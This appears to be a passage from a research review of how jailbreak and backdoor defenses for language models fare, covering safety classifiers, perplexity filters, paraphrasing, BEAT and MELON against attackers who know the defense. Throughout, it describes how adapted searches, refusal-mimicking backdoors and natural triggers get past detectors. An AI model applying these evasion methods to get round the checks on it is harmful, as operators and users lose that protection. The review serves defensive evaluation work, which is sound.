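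The two versions of Llama-Guard had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53, no better than guessing. Granite-Guardian's were between 0.13 and 0.29, so it usually rated the attacked inputs as safer than the clean ones. These figures are weak evidence of how well the classifiers recognize harm, because the prompts were ordinary and the planted output was an apology.

A classifier that gives only yes-or-no answers has an AUROC equal to the average of the share of attacks it catches and the share of clean inputs it passes. If it calls everything safe, it catches 0% and passes 100%, for an AUROC of 0.5. Llama-Guard's results are close to 0.5. Granite-Guardian's figures may be lower because an apology looks even safer than an ordinary answer.

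A safety backdoor should be much easier for these classifiers to detect, because the attacker asks for something harmful in plain words and adds a trigger, and the model gives a harmful answer. A classifier can recognize a request for help with hacking without noticing the trigger "SUDO". But Lin and colleagues didn't test safety backdoors, and their results on jailbreaks are a reason for caution. On human-written jailbreaks from HarmBench, Llama-Guard's AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.57 and Granite-Guardian's between 0.63 and 0.76. The tests included only successful jailbreaks, so harmful content evidently did not guarantee detection.

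Those jailbreaks often surround the request with a long scenario, which may have made the harm harder to recognize. A short trigger added to a plain request doesn't hide the harm in this way, so the classifiers might do better on safety backdoors than on jailbreaks. Lin and colleagues also asked a general-purpose language model whether to allow each prompt, and its results were also uneven. It did well on the apologizing backdoors and had AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.84 on a public jailbreak collection, but only about 0.55 on the HarmBench jailbreaks.

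A fair test on safety backdoors would also need to define false alarms differently. Yi and colleagues count harmful requests without a trigger as clean inputs, because BEAT is supposed to find triggers. A harm classifier would flag many of these requests, and those flags would count as false alarms, even though blocking requests the chatbot refuses anyway would make very little difference to an operator.

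## What happens when the attacker knows the defense

In most of the tests described so far, the attacker either did not know about the defense or ignored it. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defense and designs the attack to get past it. Adaptive attacks have broken many jailbreak defenses that looked nearly perfect against fixed attacks. Researchers have run far fewer adaptive tests on backdoor defenses, but in a recent one, the attack completely defeated BEAT, which had caught nearly all safety-backdoor attacks in its original tests.

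### Who gets to react

A jailbreak attacker can keep revising a prompt against the running system, as often as the operator allows. A backdoor attacker has to choose the trigger during training, before the system is deployed, and so has to guess which defense the operator will install. But they can privately test the trigger against any published defense.

Let $a(D)$ be the best attack that an attacker can design against defense $D$, and let $\mathrm{ASR}(a, D)$ be the success rate of attack $a$ when the operator uses $D$. A fixed attack, designed with no defense in mind, achieves $\mathrm{ASR}(a(\varnothing), D)$. The two informed attackers achieve

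$$\underbrace{\mathrm{ASR}\big(a(D),\, D\big)}_{\text{jailbreak}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\mathrm{ASR}\big(a(\hat D),\, D\big)}_{\text{backdoor}},$$

where $\hat D$ is the planter's guess. If the guess is right, the planter is in a stronger position than the jailbreak attacker, because the planter can adapt the model's weights as well as the string. If the operator later changes something the planter relied on, the backdoor may stop working or become visible. The person who uses the trigger can still vary the rest of the prompt, however, so even a backdoor attacker has some room to react.

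A fair test of a jailbreak defense therefore needs attackers who optimize against the whole defended system, with enough time and computation that a failed attack is evidence about the defense and not just their limited resources. A fair test of a backdoor defense needs new backdoors designed to evade it, which means training a model for every attempt. Researchers also have to check that these backdoors still work, since a broken backdoor can escape detection without posing a threat. Ideally, they would report one result for an attacker who guessed every detail of the defense correctly and another for an operator who changed some of those details after the model was trained.

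### Perplexity filters and paraphrasing

Jain and colleagues tested adaptive attacks in 2023 and found it surprisingly hard to make them succeed. They modified GCG to also keep the prompt's perplexity low. When they gave this second goal even a modest weight, almost all prompts passed the whole-prompt filter and about 20% passed the windowed one, but the attack worked little better than the plain harmful request. The most successful variant had an attack success rate of 52% and passed the windowed filter 32% of the time. If those two outcomes were independent, about one attempt in six would have achieved both.

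The paraphrase defense did worse. With full access to a paraphraser, Jain and colleagues got it to return a 10-token attack string intact. They gave a single example rather than a success rate, and they expected the attack to be harder if the attacker could not inspect the paraphraser.

Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, tested both defenses on a harmless task. They trained three chatbots never to write the word "purple" and then tried to make them write it. A reply either contains the word or doesn't, so the results don't depend on a judge's idea of harm. The table gives the share of prompts on which the attack succeeded.

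| Chatbot | Paraphrasing, ordinary GCG | Paraphrasing, adapted attack | Perplexity filter, ordinary GCG | Perplexity filter, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, instruction-tuned | 0% | 89.8% | 0% | 100% |
| Vicuna | 0% | 62.5% | 0% | 93.3% |
| Llama-2-chat | 0.4% | 82.1% | 0% | 75.8% |

Almost all the adapted prompts had lower perplexity than every natural prompt, so any upper limit low enough to block them would also have blocked all the natural prompts. Perplexity was averaged over the whole prompt, and a filter that measured it over shorter windows of text might have done better.

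Kim and colleagues argue that an attacker can always exploit the gap between what an input filter measures and what the operator wants to prevent. Checking each reply for the word "purple" would have stopped every attack in the experiment, but real harms are much harder to define. When Kim and colleagues applied a harm classifier from the HarmBench benchmark to a chatbot's answers to ordinary reading-comprehension questions, it rejected 64% of the answers.

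*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* tests a windowed filter in a more informative way. It treats the filter as a constraint and measures how much success an attack loses by always satisfying it. The paper counts how often each pair of neighboring tokens occurs in a collection of one trillion tokens. The probability of a token $w_n$ after $w_{n-1}$ is

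$$P(w_n \mid w_{n-1}) = \frac{C(w_{n-1}, w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})},$$

where $C$ is a count, with a small correction so that unseen pairs do not get a probability of zero. The perplexity of an 8-token window is the geometric mean of $1/P$ over its seven pairs:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left(\prod_{n=2}^{8}\frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}.$$

A prompt has to stay below 38,276 in every window, a limit that lets through 99.9% of ordinary prompts. An attack counts as successful only if it stays under this limit and gets a harmful answer. The measure is the same for every chatbot and shows which pairs of tokens make a prompt unusual. Its main weakness as a practical filter is that the text collection is mostly English. The filter rejected 38% of plain requests translated into French and 69% of those translated into Finnish.

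The paper tested five attacks on ten open models. Without a filter, the strongest attack, a random search called PRS, had an average ASR of 89%. The filter stopped the original version of PRS almost completely, but the adapted version still had an ASR of 82%. A test with fixed attacks would therefore have shown a reduction of nearly 89 percentage points, although the reduction was only 7 points against an attacker who knew about the filter. GCG's ASR fell from 28% to 24% after adaptation. PAIR, which writes readable text anyway, stayed at 13%.

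A stricter limit gave more protection. On 50 requests to Llama-2-7B, the attack success rate of adapted PRS was 62% when the filter passed 99.9% of ordinary text, and at most about 25% when it passed only 95%. An operator can use these figures to decide whether the extra protection is worth blocking one ordinary prompt in twenty.

The same experiment helps explain the results from 2023. PRS also reached an ASR of 62% against the kind of windowed filter that Jain and colleagues used, but it needed about 4.5 times as much computation as against the token-pair filter. Some of the earlier filter's apparent strength therefore came from the amount of computation needed to search for prompts. Jonas Geiping co-wrote both papers, and the later one says that the weak attacks in the earlier one created "a false sense of security".

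### Stronger searches and human attackers

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They adapted several automated search methods to the defenses and held a competition with more than 500 human attackers. The attack success rate exceeded 90% for most of the defenses, although the rates originally reported for most of them were near zero. On a subset of the tasks, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded on every task.

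The 12 defenses did not include a perplexity filter, a paraphraser or SmoothLLM, so the results are only indirect evidence about those tools. The most similar defenses were four classifiers trained to recognize malicious prompts. Three of them let through more than 90% of the adapted attacks, and the fourth let through 71%.

Like BEAT, two other defenses depended on a secret. One of them, MELON, runs the model a second time with a hidden prompt and compares what the model does in the two runs. An automated search had an attack success rate of 76% against MELON without any information about how it worked and 95% with full knowledge of it, so keeping the prompt secret helped somewhat.

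There is less evidence on smoothing. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes the work on SmoothLLM, reports that GCG was no stronger when it attacked the defended model directly. This is reassuring only if GCG is a good way to search for such attacks, and the perplexity results show that the failure of one search method can be misleading.

Readable attacks may need little adaptation to pass a perplexity filter. In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026), PAIR succeeded against models behind such a filter in 12% to 98% of cases, depending on the model. The public jailbreaks that Pratap and colleagues collected passed a perplexity filter unchanged.

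Researchers disagree about how powerful the attacker in a fair test should be. Jain and colleagues think it is unrealistic to assume an attacker can inspect every part of a commercial system. They also argue that a defense is useful if it makes attacks require much more computation, and they limited their own attacker to 513,000 model evaluations. Nasr and colleagues reply that a defense should not count as secure if someone can break it with a day of ordinary GPU time. An operator who mainly worries about casual misuse can reasonably side with Jain and colleagues, but results from a limited attacker don't show what a determined one could do. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls adaptive evaluation a prerequisite for credible safety claims.

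### BEAT against an informed planter

Yi and colleagues tested BEAT, which uses a secret harmful request as its probe, against several attackers who planted backdoors knowing about the defense. Every test used a Llama-3.1-8B model, and all but the grammatical one used the trigger "SUDO". The table shows what changed in each test.

| Change to the attack | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Harmful answer spread over two exchanges | 0.999 |
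| Trigger works for only one class of harmful requests | 0.997 |
| 10 poisoned training examples instead of 50 | Above 0.99 |
| Grammatical pattern as the trigger | 0.937 |
| User of the trigger also tries to control the start of the reply | 0.886 |
| Planter hides the shift in the model's outputs as far as possible | 0.800 |
| Replies resemble refusals at first | 0.474 |
| Planter knows the probe | 0.426 |

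BEAT withstood the smaller changes well. Using fewer poisoned examples also made the backdoor less effective, so it gave the planter little advantage. When the planter knew the probe, BEAT did worse than guessing. Yi and colleagues consider this scenario unrealistic because there are endless possible probes and the operator can keep changing them. This is a good argument against a planter who has prepared for one probe, since they cannot respond to a new one.

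Hiding the shift in the outputs seemed to make the backdoor much less effective. As the attacker put more weight on hiding it, BEAT's AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.800, but the ASR also fell, from 60% to 15%. The backdoor that imitated refusals evaded BEAT at its default setting, which samples ten words of each reply, but the AUROC recovered to 0.961 when Yi and colleagues sampled 50.

These figures may overstate how well BEAT works because they include only the AUROC. As with the request-specific jailbreaks, BEAT might miss a large share of the attacks in the row with an AUROC of 0.886.

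Zhang and colleagues later tested BEAT against a different backdoor designed to look like refusal. On the same Llama model, the backdoor had an ASR of 98.6%, and BEAT caught none of the attacks at a 5% false alarm rate. The planter did not need to know the probe. The disguise did not reduce the backdoor's success either, since two conventional backdoors in the same study had ASRs of 95% and 97%. The drop in attack success that Yi and colleagues observed therefore came from the way they tried to hide the backdoor, and another planter could avoid it.

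Sampling 20 tokens instead of 10 did not help BEAT, and on an unpoisoned model it raised the share of prompts BEAT flagged from zero to as much as 17%. Zhang and colleagues did not try samples as long as the 50 words that had worked for Yi and colleagues, so a longer sample might still reveal the backdoor.

BEAT's results on jailbreaks all come from fixed attacks. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that someone who searched for jailbreaks while BEAT was running might get past it, and they leave the question to future work. A secret probe should protect less against such an attacker than against someone who plants a backdoor, because the jailbreak attacker can learn by seeing which prompts BEAT blocks. The result for MELON suggests that an attacker may not need to learn the secret.

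### Do fixed attacks overstate backdoor defenses too?

With both BEAT and perplexity filters, an early test suggested that evading the defense would ruin the attack, but a later attacker evaded it with little or no loss of effectiveness. Two examples can't show how often this happens, but they are a good reason not to treat one informed attacker's failure as proof that a defense works.

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and found that the defenses were almost never tested against attackers who knew about them. When Abad, Krček and colleagues retested some of the defenses under harder conditions, the defenses performed substantially worse. These experiments used image models, so the size of the drop may not apply to language models.

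Someone who plants a backdoor can sometimes evade a detector without knowing that it exists. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) found that tools that inspect a whole model for backdoors were significantly worse at detecting one that had been trained either more or less intensively than usual. In *AutoBackdoor* (2025), GPT-4 recognized nearly all prompts with older, simple triggers, but natural-sounding triggers written by an AI agent easily evaded it. Testing a defense on a few standard backdoors may therefore overstate how well it works, even against attackers who make no special effort to evade it.

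Some defenses have held up better. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a detector that reads the model's internal layers against an attacker who plants a backdoor knowing exactly how the detector works. Under moderate pressure to evade detection, three backdoors remained fully detectable. Under the strongest pressure, about 16% of attacks using one backdoor and 4% using another escaped detection. The paper suggests that more pressure would stop the backdoor from working, but this conclusion depends on a single method of evasion, as did the conclusion about BEAT.

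Evading one defense can also expose a backdoor to another. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports a trigger that evaded a detector that inspects the model, but the backdoor then also responded to ordinary words of praise, with a median ASR of 42% over 20 such words, so someone might discover it by accident. ONION, a perplexity filter that requires no information about the backdoor, found and removed the trigger words from poisoned inputs.

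Combining defenses may therefore help more against planters than against jailbreak attackers. Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of detectors because their attackers could keep revising a prompt until it passed all of them. A planter has to find a trigger and a set of weights that will pass every check the operator might use, including checks nobody has invented yet. But a planter who expects ONION can choose an ordinary sentence as the trigger, so combining defenses has this advantage only if the operator uses at least one check the planter did not foresee.
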